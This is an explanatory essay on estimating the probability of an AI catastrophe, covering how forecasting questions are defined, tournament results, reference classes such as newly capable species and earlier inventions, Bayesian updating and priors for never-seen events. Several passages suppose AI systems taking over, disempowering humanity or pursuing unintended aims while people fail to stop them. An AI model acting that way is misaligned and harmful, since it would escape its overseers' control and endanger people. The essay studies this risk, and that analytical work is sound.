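# Estimating the probability of rare AI catastrophes from base rates and physical limits

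## Stating the question and the kinds of evidence

A global AI catastrophe is a hypothetical disaster in which artificial intelligence kills a large part of humanity, causes human extinction, or leaves people permanently without control over their future. Researchers and forecasters have been estimating its probability for more than a decade. They call this probability p(doom), a term that circulated on internet forums and among AI researchers before newspapers took it up in 2023. The estimates reflect two broad worries, that people could use very capable AI to make weapons and that they could lose control of the AI itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, covers both.

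No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate a rate by counting past cases. Analysts of engineered pandemics and all-out nuclear war face the same problem. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims across 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, and concluded that no single method was best. They also found that researchers often kept citing poorly made estimates when better ones existed.

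The remaining evidence is indirect: how comparable events turned out, how long the world has gone without the catastrophe in question, how often smaller disasters happen, and what physics and engineering permit. We can use this evidence only after we state a definite question.

### Fixing the question

"There is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" has no definite meaning until the speaker settles four things: the outcome, the deadline, the conditions, and what counts as AI having caused it. Two questions that settle most of this make good standard examples:

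- The catastrophe question: will AI kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100?
- The extinction question: will AI reduce humanity below 5,000 people, by 2100?

Both come from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe how specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) spent four months trying to persuade one another. Karger explains the split between the two outcomes in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

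The catastrophe question concerns the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 820 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* questions whether anything in recorded history would meet the 10% threshold. The extinction question sets a far higher threshold, a collapse to 5,000 people, or about one survivor in 1.6 million. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave 2.13% to the catastrophe question and 0.38% to the extinction question. Anyone who gives extinction the higher probability has made a mistake, because a collapse to 5,000 people would also involve a catastrophe.

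A third outcome, disempowerment, is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not people die. It partly overlaps with the other two. Extinction would also be disempowerment, but a billion people could die and leave the survivors in control, or AI systems could take over without killing anyone. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) therefore gathers separate benchmarks for human extinction and for AI capturing humanity's available resources.

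"Major AI harm" can include relatively small disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 62% probability that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If "AI disaster" is left undefined, both this figure and the 0.38% could be given as its probability.

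Extending the deadline can only raise the probability. Without a deadline, the extinction question becomes trivial. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, human extinction, partly on the ground that extinction is inevitable sooner or later.

How fast the probability grows with the length of the window depends on whether the risk recurs every year or comes from a single event, a distinction Freitas-Groff makes. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one occurrence in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 1 − 0.999⁷⁴, or about 7%. If the 0.1% applies only to the first time somebody builds human-level AI, it stays at 0.1% for any window that includes that event.

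The assumed conditions matter at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
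| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Every figure in the table is a conditional probability, the chance of the outcome given that something else is true. An unconditional estimate weights each figure by the chance of its condition. Someone who thinks these two worlds are the only possibilities, and who gives the rapid one 30%, should estimate 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% by 2100. Two people could accept the whole bottom row and still estimate 3% and 9%, because one gives rapid progress a 12.5% chance and the other 87.5%. They agree on how dangerous the result would be and disagree only about the speed of AI research.

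Beard and colleagues generally take estimates to include an unstated assumption of business as usual, with people working to reduce the risk about as hard as they did at the time of the estimate. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk, since it leaves out safeguards that people have yet to invent. It also means that an alarming estimate can be right when it is made, even if it then prompts action that prevents the disaster.

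A forecast can also be conditional on a catastrophe occurring. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Tamay, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, asked whether a global catastrophe, *if one occurs*, will be due to an AI failure. The combined answer of 368 forecasters was 35% in October 2024. To get the probability of an AI catastrophe, one has to multiply this figure by the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause. If that is 10%, the product is 3.5%.

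The question must also specify what counts as AI causing a catastrophe. One rule would count every disaster that would not have happened without AI, and a narrower one would count only those in which an AI system was the main actor. If a terrorist group took laboratory advice from a chatbot and released a virus that killed a billion people, the disaster might well count under the first rule but not the second. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 deaths*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, excluded disasters in which people used AI merely as a research assistant, but included those in which a person told an AI to cause the disaster and left the detailed planning to it.

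Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also disagreed about this. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it, while others considered the non-AI paths large risks in themselves. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median forecast for 2100 was a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by that year and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

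Risk estimates that cover all causes are easy to mistake for estimates of the risk from AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a summary of the 2022 tournament, reports that the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%. The median AI specialist in the tournament put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%.

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from far below 1% to over 90%, partly because people are answering different questions. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. The median sceptic put the probability of existential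 catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%, more than 160 times as high. When asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the same groups said 30% and 40%, so changing the outcome and deadline removed most of the gap. But both groups had used the same definition of existential catastrophe and discussed the question for weeks, so clarifying terms will not reconcile their estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

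### Probability without a track record

Beard and colleagues describe two common accounts of probability. On the frequentist account, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions, such as spins of a roulette wheel. On the Bayesian account, it is a degree of belief, which a person holds for stated reasons and revises as evidence comes in. Since there is no series of repetitions from which to measure how often AI catastrophes happen, any probability given for one is a degree of belief, even when it is partly based on the frequencies of other things.

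That makes some people distrust such estimates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has himself given 10–20%, yet Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". He may be right about how most people arrive at theirs, but a degree of belief can still be better or worse founded. Its holder can give reasons, others can challenge each one, and the arithmetic has to be consistent.

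### The outside view and the inside view

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pointed out that people planning a project tend to focus on its details and neglect how similar projects went, so they underestimate costs, delays and risks. Forecasting from the details of the case is called the inside view. The outside view starts from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and uses the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set.

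Planners now use the method routinely, and an early application shows its value and its limits. In October 2004 the engineering consultants Ove Arup and Partners Scotland reviewed the business case for a tram line in Edinburgh. The project's own forecast was £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. Based on how past projects had turned out, the consultants calculated that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough, and they warned that even this was probably too low. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices, so the outside view had improved the forecast but still left it far too low.

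Transport projects are an easy case for base rates because many are on record, but people disagree about which past events are comparable to an AI catastrophe at all.

An inside view models the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe: someone builds AI of a certain ability, the system pursues aims its makers did not intend, it gains access to the means of doing harm, and people fail to stop it. The analyst estimates the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiplies the estimates. This method can account for what is new about AI, which a base rate by construction cannot. But it depends on the analyst identifying the right steps, and a vivid story can make each step seem more likely than it is.

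### Updating on evidence

The two views need not compete. A base rate can supply the prior, the probability held before looking at some piece of evidence, and the particulars of the case then shift it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift, and it is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

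posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Take a smoke alarm that goes off at night. The householder reckons that her house catches fire on one night in 10,000, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. The alarm sounds on 90% of nights with a fire and on 0.1% of nights without one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The posterior odds are 900 to 9,999, or a probability of about 8%. The alarm is good evidence and there is still probably no fire. Now she smells smoke, which she judges 20 times more probable if the house is burning. Another multiplication gives 18,000 to 9,999, or 64%, and she should be out of bed. (Multiplying twice like this is legitimate only if the two clues are independent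 once one knows whether there is a fire. If burnt toast tends to set off the alarm and also make the smell, she has counted some of her evidence twice.)

If she had started from a prior of one night in a million, the same two clues would have left her estimate under 2%. With much more evidence, the estimates from the two priors would end up close together. Beard and colleagues observe that we don't have that much evidence about existential risk, so the prior has a disproportionate influence on the answer. This is why so much of the argument about AI catastrophe is about which prior to use.

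### Upper bounds and best estimates

Some methods give only an upper bound, which is a value the probability is unlikely to exceed, given stated assumptions. Suppose 300 patients take a new drug and none dies of it. If the true death rate were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths, so the rate is unlikely to be above 1%. The best estimate may be much lower. If the drug is closely related to aspirin, for example, the best estimate might be one in a million, and a trial of 300 patients is too small to show a rate that low.

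An alarmed reader may quote a 1% ceiling on the risk of catastrophe as an estimate that the risk is 1%, while a complacent reader may mistake a low ceiling on one route to catastrophe, such as engineered pandemics, for a ceiling on the total risk. A best estimate for that one route works as a floor on the total, because the total chance of catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance by a single route.

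After defining the question, an analyst chooses comparison cases, works out what a record of no catastrophes implies, and extrapolates from smaller disasters and near misses. The analyst then considers physical limits on ways of killing everyone and engineering limits on how fast AI could gain power. The remaining steps are to allow for errors in the argument itself, check whether the evidence can support a high probability, and compare the result with forecasters' conclusions before combining everything into one worked estimate.

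## Choosing comparison cases

In 1876 the logician John Venn considered how likely a man called John Smith was to live to 61. Smith was a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. He belonged to two groups, Englishmen of fifty and people with tuberculosis, and the second had a much worse record of survival.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who named it, proposed using the narrowest class that contains the event and has adequate statistics, a rule restated in *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013). If Smith is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, the class of such men is a better choice than all Englishmen, provided that enough of them are on record. Adding further facts about Smith, such as his job or his town, makes the class more like him but smaller, until it contains only Smith. For AI, the narrowest class is "times when somebody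 built a machine more capable than humanity", and it is empty. Every usable class is broader and contains cases that differ from AI in ways that may matter.

Switching to a different theory of probability doesn't help much with the problem of choosing comparison cases. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability faces its own version of the problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that it is a problem, because it holds that a probability always depends on how the forecaster describes the event. That may be right, but anyone who has to act on a probability must still choose a description.

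### Six classes for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried six broader classes in 2023 for superhuman AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that outperforms people. The table gives his weighted means for extinction and for captured resources over the first fifty years after such an AI arrives. A dash marks a figure he did not estimate.

| Class | What he counted | Extinction or nearest equivalent | Resources captured |
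| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly capable species | Species driven extinct; land and biomass taken | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated odds for asteroids, pandemics and others | 0.0054% | – |
| Governments and corporations | Shares of spending, jobs and assets | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | Inventions that could have looked threatening or transformative | 3.94% | 13.7% (chance of transforming the world) |
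| AI systems to date | Serious incidents; work that AI could automate | 0.072% | 30.5% |
| Product defects | Recalls and withdrawals | 2.29% | – |

The figure for known threats averages published estimates for asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks, nuclear war and several other dangers. Freitas-Groff left out estimates based only on someone's judgement. The best reason to use this class is that killing every human is very hard, whatever the cause. The best objection is that an AI with a motive to kill people might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. The figure also depends on what counts as a trial. The mean is 0.0054% over fifty years in which a threat merely exists, but 0.12%, more than twenty times as high, if a trial is an actual occurrence, such as a biological attack.

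Governments and corporations combine many minds, so they may be the only superhuman agents that people have dealt with so far. His measures, which included US government spending (44% of GDP) and corporations' share of global assets (more than half), averaged 40%. He halved this in case AI took as long to gain resources as these institutions did. But governments and corporations consist of people, who vote and own shares, so it is hard to say what the institutions have taken from anyone. Another of his measures is the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state, few of whom would say that the state had captured them. He gives no extinction figure for this class. He considered counting dying languages and the decline of self-employment, but decided that these were mostly assimilation.

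He thinks superhuman AI fits most naturally among earlier inventions. No invention has killed everyone, so he got the 3.94% from a formula for estimating the rate of an outcome that has never occurred. He also had to judge which inventions would have frightened a reasonable person at the time, and the result ranges from 0.61% to 6.33% depending on how he grouped them.

As a comparison case, AI systems to date have the advantage of being AI. He took incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and fitted curves to them to estimate how often an incident would kill 8 billion people. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and most gave a probability of practically zero, so the 0.072% reflects the few that gave a higher one. The systems in the database were also far weaker than the one in question. For resources, he relied mainly on a McKinsey study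 of automation from 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT. His mean of 30.5% is lower than the lowest estimate he lists for it, 34.3%, so he either made a mistake or applied an adjustment he does not explain.

AI systems are products, and product defects are well recorded. In the United States, manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, and 1.35% of new drugs left the market for safety reasons. It is hard to say which of these corresponds to the end of humanity. The estimated chance of dying from recalled meat is only about one in 5 billion, so the mean of 2.29% combines vastly different figures. Recalls also become more common when regulators get stricter, so the measured defect rate can rise while products become safer.

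Combining all this, Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with a mean of 0.03% to 4% depending on the averaging method. He estimates that AGI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's current resources. He expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between these two ranges.

His fifty-year period starts when superhuman AI arrives, so a forecast for 2070 should also allow for the chance that it arrives late or never. The raw figures for extinction run from 0 to 67%. The headline range is narrower, so it already reflects a good deal of judgement.

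### The analogy with species

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to newly capable species and the next most to known threats, although the two means differ by a factor of more than 1,200. People who worry about AI often compare it to a new species. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If intelligence tends to bring power over others, intelligent animals should tend to have that power, so their record is a test of the argument.

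His calculation starts with megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant sloths. About half of the megafauna species died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% / 8 = 6.25%. If all 450 species of primate count as clever newcomers, the average is 0.11%. Counting by genus, the next larger grouping, he divides 67% by 4 for great apes or by 72 for primates.

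| Victims | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megafauna, by genus | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna, by species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Each percentage here is the chance that an intelligent new species causes extinctions, multiplied by the share of other species lost if it does. The highest is more than 1,800 times the lowest, even though all of them describe the same animals' effect on the same planet.

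From left to right, the classes add members that look less and less like superhuman AI, and it is hard to see why including lemurs, for example, should lower the estimate. But Freitas-Groff cites the researcher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled what happens to them. A lead in intelligence evidently isn't always enough to give one species control over another. A class containing only humans leaves out the less relevant animals, but it has only one member.

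The estimate also depends on which species are compared with humans. People study the megafauna of this period largely because so many of them disappeared, so choosing them biases the estimate upward. Humans are large and breed slowly, like many of the animals that died out, but they number 8 billion and live in almost every habitat on land. Humans wiped out 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, and 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Which continents are the better comparison depends on how abruptly powerful AI arrives.

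Speed is another problem, because the human record covers tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would move no faster than a biological species, and in that case he set the human-based figures to zero for the first fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that AI would perform as many computations in that time as humanity had in its whole history. The resulting mean is 6.69% in his summary and 8.24% in the body of his document, a small discrepancy compared with the differences in the table.

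Islands supply a larger sample. When people bring cats or rats to an island, the local birds face abilities they have never had to cope with. Each introduced species of mammal predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect. Ten such predators, if their effects were independent, would give the bird nearly a 6% chance of extinction. The risk from AI could add up in the same way, since the world may get many kinds of powerful AI.

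Other members of the genus *Homo* seem a closer match than mammoths for people facing AI, because Neanderthals competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same things. When a reader suggested this class, the collection's author replied that he had found only two species that modern humans might have driven extinct, the Neanderthals and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia. He considered the evidence on *Homo floresiensis* weak, and the paper he thought best attributed most extinctions in the genus to climate change. One extinction among about 18 species is 5.6%, close to his other averages, but he thought the count too uncertain to include.

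The genus *Homo* is a questionable set of comparison cases for estimating how often *Homo sapiens* drives related species extinct. It includes species such as *Homo habilis* that died out long before *Homo sapiens* existed, and an extinction that *Homo sapiens* could not have caused should not count as a trial. If only four other species were still alive when modern humans spread, and the Neanderthals were the only one they drove extinct, the rate would be 25%. If the Neanderthals disappeared by interbreeding, and that counts as survival, the rate would be zero.

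The resource figures depend just as much on the choice of measure. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their domesticated species account for 0.016% of global biomass. Measuring human power by land therefore gives a figure about 3,000 times as high as measuring it by biomass.

### The case against using any class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on these estimates because they vary with the choice of comparison cases. The variation is smaller for easier forecasts. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer uses, which is good enough for insurance. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast, but a Greek exit from the euro can still be compared to past failed negotiations or forced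 currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI much less like any past event. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster without a reference class could still argue from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can calculate how much dust would ruin the world's agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, which leaves forecasters with personal judgement, perhaps backed by a good record on other questions.

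They argue that such a record is of little use when the risk is tiny. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a figure below 1%, it would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule to be 95% sure that the other would score better. Under another rule, it would take about a trillion. Somebody could therefore exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without visibly damaging their record.

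Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), which defends assigning probabilities to one-off events. But they hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want to restrict AI development have to justify their estimates. They prefer policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible.

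Part of this criticism does not apply to Freitas-Groff. His classes concern what happens once superhuman AI exists, and a separate forecast can estimate whether it will exist. The point about losing control does apply to him, because people design AI, whereas the mammoths in his comparison did not design humans.

Hickman (2024), who was working for Metaculus at the time, answered the essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that probabilities are useful even without a clear reference class, as with nuclear escalation, where the record consists of several close calls and one war in which a country used nuclear weapons. Her main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, when commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade, the combined Metaculus forecast was 34%. It rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

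But those forecasters could follow troop movements, had a long history of wars to draw on, and learned the outcome within three months. Someone estimating the chance of extinction from AI has none of these advantages.

Hickman is more convincing when she points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but comparing two risks requires some idea of their size. A government that decides to do nothing also relies on an estimate, even if unstated. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 0.01% and 1%, but it does not show that the lower figure is the safer assumption.

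*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials, and risk managers often have to rely on experts' qualitative judgements. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands a precise frequency before acting. But the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier shuttle flights, and postponing a launch means giving up much less than postponing a technology.

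### When the outside view ends the discussion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction by AI, distrusts reference classes for a different reason. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he complains that people appeal to the outside view to stop others from arguing. He accepts that it works for predicting when students will finish their homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they had in the past. Predicting that they will finish the next essay a day before its deadline is like predicting the next ball drawn from a barrel after many similar draws.

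Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI doesn't belong to any set of closely similar past cases. One commentator grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which sped up growth, and projected an economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky could equally compare it with the origin of life. He calls this choosing between comparisons "reference class tennis", and expects that whatever happens, people will say afterwards that AI resembled the class that fits the outcome. He prefers to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

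Hanson had already replied to an earlier version of the complaint in *Parsing The Parable* (2008). He said that he had never claimed his outside view was the only one or that it overruled every inside view, and that he considered the two about equally valuable. In the comments under Yudkowsky's later essay, he added that causal reasoning also relies on broad concepts, in this case "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that one should ask how well other people have done when reasoning with them. This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky, because if AI is too new for base rates, nobody has had the chance to test a causal theory of it either.

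Freitas-Groff answers that a reference class should start a discussion rather than settle it, and that even trading rival classes back and forth is informative because it shows which class each person needs to reach their number. In his collection, only the megafauna give an extinction probability around 50% or higher. Anyone who claims that base rates alone support such a figure is relying on the record of one species, humans, though other arguments may still support it. The range across his six classes is not a confidence interval, and if none of them resembles AI in the ways that matter, the true probability could easily lie outside it.

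The dispute is partly about words. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, found people using "outside view" for extrapolating trends, for deferring to experts, and even for the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He would reserve "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and call looser comparisons analogies. By this standard, all six of Freitas-Groff's classes are analogies. The human species resembles superhuman AI in some important ways but is a single case, while product recalls are plentiful but barely resemble it. Analogies can still be evidence, but the success of reference classes in forecasting homework and building projects doesn't justify trusting analogies as much.

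### What makes a class usable

The outcomes of the comparison cases should have causes that would also apply to AI. Yudkowsky's barrel suggests checking whether AI differs from the cases more than they differ from one another. If a class of cases shares only some of these causes with AI, an analyst can still use it for the part of the estimate that depends on them. Asteroids and pandemics can help show how hard it is to kill scattered survivors, and the human record can help show whether a more capable newcomer displaces others. Neither is a good guide to whether engineers can make a machine do what they want.

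The analyst should write down the rule for including cases before looking at the outcomes. "Every land mammal over 40 kilograms that humans met for the first time" is a reasonable rule because it includes species that survived as well as those that died out. "The great extinctions caused by humans" is useless for estimating a rate because it contains only extinctions. A list of inventions now remembered as dangerous has a similar problem, since it leaves out those that caused alarm and then turned out to be harmless.

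The trials must also be countable, and two people applying the same rule should get the same number. The genus *Homo* fails this test, because one person might count 18 trials and another four. It also matters how many of the cases are independent. Many megafauna species died out, but they all met the same newcomer, so they count as only one trial of what clever newcomers do.

No class for AI does well on all of these points, so it is better to report several side by side, with the weight given to each. Suppose an analyst uses two classes: newly capable species, at 6.69%, and known threats, at 0.0054%. With equal weights the average is about 3.3%, and with nine-tenths of the weight on known threats it is 0.67%. Either way, almost the whole estimate comes from the species class. A reader who sees only "3.3%" cannot tell that it depends on how much AI resembles a new species.

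## Turning a record of no catastrophes into a probability

The 3.94% that Freitas-Groff gives for earlier inventions comes from a record with no extinctions. Dividing the number of extinctions by the number of inventions can't give the right probability, because the result would be 0% after either one harmless invention or a million, even though a million are far better evidence of safety.

### Three formulas

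Suppose an outcome could have occurred in any of n trials and never did. If the trials were independent and the outcome had probability p in each, the chance of it never occurring was (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, the chance of seven trials without the outcome is 48%, so seven such trials are weak evidence against a 10% risk. The chance of 81 trials without it is only about 1 in 5,000.

An upper bound comes straight from this expression. For a 95% bound, the analyst looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

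95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it gives the 1% ceiling for the 300 patients who took a new drug and survived.

A best estimate takes more, since the analyst has to decide how probable each value of p seemed before the first trial. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced this when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. For an event that has never happened, weighting each value by (1 − p)ⁿ and taking the average gives his rule of succession:

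Laplace's estimate = 1/(n + 2)

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains the rule as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. The Jeffreys prior, also written Beta(0.5, 0.5), is a common alternative. It puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, since many things almost always happen or almost never do. It amounts to adding half an imaginary event and half an imaginary non-event:

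Jeffreys estimate = 0.5/(n + 1)

### What counts as a trial

Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys formula to three different counts of threatening inventions. His percentages for the first fifty years after an invention imply the number of trials in each count.

| What he counted | Trials | Jeffreys | Laplace | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
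| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 28% |
| Threatening inventions, estimated from the share of today's emerging technologies that look dangerous | about 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 35% |

The rule of three doesn't work for the bottom row, where it would give 43%. Someone could cite the same history to support any number from 0.61% to 35%. Freitas-Groff also reports 99% bounds, ranging from 5.5% to 48.7%. He suggests treating even his Jeffreys figures as something like upper bounds, because they start from even odds of extinction and ignore all other evidence, such as how long humanity has already lasted.

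Part of the gap between the first two rows comes only from counting in different units. Eighty-one inventions in nine categories average nine per category. If superhuman AI also arrives as a series of nine threatening inventions, the finer count gives a 5.1% chance that at least one of them kills everyone, almost the same as the coarser count gives for one more category. The two conflict only when an analyst divides the past into single inventions but treats all of AI as one. The bottom row reflects a real disagreement, because it implies that only about seven past inventions, rather than 81, would have looked threatening.

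The formula also doesn't account for how long each invention has existed. Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate is 0.54% for the first ten years after an invention and 0.61% for the first fifty. If the danger were spread evenly over time, the fifty-year figure would be nearly five times the ten-year one. The two figures differ only because the ten-year count includes more inventions (about 91), presumably because more inventions have existed for ten years than for fifty.

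When each trial is a period of calendar time, the length of the period hardly affects the result. Davidson wanted to estimate the chance that somebody would build AGI by 2036, given that researchers had been trying since 1956 without success. He was forecasting an invention rather than a disaster, but the statistical problem is the same. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials, after n trials without one, is m/(n + m + 1). With 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/81, or 20%. Counting in months gives 192/961, which is also 20%. But when he defined a trial as one researcher's work for one year, the estimate rose to 71%, because the number of researchers was growing so fast that many more of those trials lay ahead.

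An estimate of AI catastrophe can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that every use of an AI system is a trial and that use doubles every year. Each new year then contains as many trials as all the earlier years combined, so Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of catastrophe in the coming year. The estimate stays at 50% no matter how many years pass without a catastrophe.

### Choosing a starting probability

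Nobody should believe that result, because the prior is unreasonable. Before any trials, when n is zero, both Laplace's formula and the Jeffreys formula give a 50% chance that the first use of the first AI system will destroy the world. Davidson found the same problem in his own forecast, where Laplace's rule implied a 91% chance that researchers would build AGI within ten years of starting. The rule ignores the common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

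His solution, which he calls a semi-informative prior, lets the analyst choose the starting probability. If the first trial has a probability of 1/N, then after n clean trials the probability for the next one is:

1/(N + n/v)

Davidson calls v the number of "virtual successes". The smaller it is, the faster the estimate falls as trials pass without a catastrophe. His formula reduces to Laplace's rule when N = 2 and v = 1, and to the Jeffreys formula when N = 2 and v = 0.5. Davidson considers values of v between 0.5 and 1 reasonable and finds that the choice within this range has little effect on the estimate. The choice of N has a large effect, as the results for v = 1 show.

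| Probability for the first trial | After 7 clean trials | After 81 clean trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.93% | 0.55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.099% | 0.093% |

Whether there were seven trials or 81 matters a lot if an analyst starts with a probability of 1 in 2, but very little if the analyst starts at 1 in 1,000, because neither record is long enough to change such a low estimate much.

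Davidson went back to reference classes to choose N. For AGI, these included 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms the nature of work. He settled on a probability of about 1 in 300 for the first year of effort, and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. Starting from 1 in 300 lowers the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. His final estimate was 8%, after he gave some weight to other kinds of trial and to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

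One candidate for the prior probability that a new invention causes extinction is Freitas-Groff's 0.12% for each actual occurrence of a known threat. Eighty-one harmless inventions lower that only to about 0.11%. The same formula is unsuitable for his 6.69% for newly capable species, because that figure describes newcomers more capable than the incumbents. None of the 81 inventions was more capable than humanity, so their harmlessness provides hardly any evidence about the risk from such newcomers.

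Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence that AGI was far off. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The same reasoning applies to catastrophe. Someone who cites the absence of disasters to support a risk of one in a million is relying almost entirely on an opinion they held before looking at the record.

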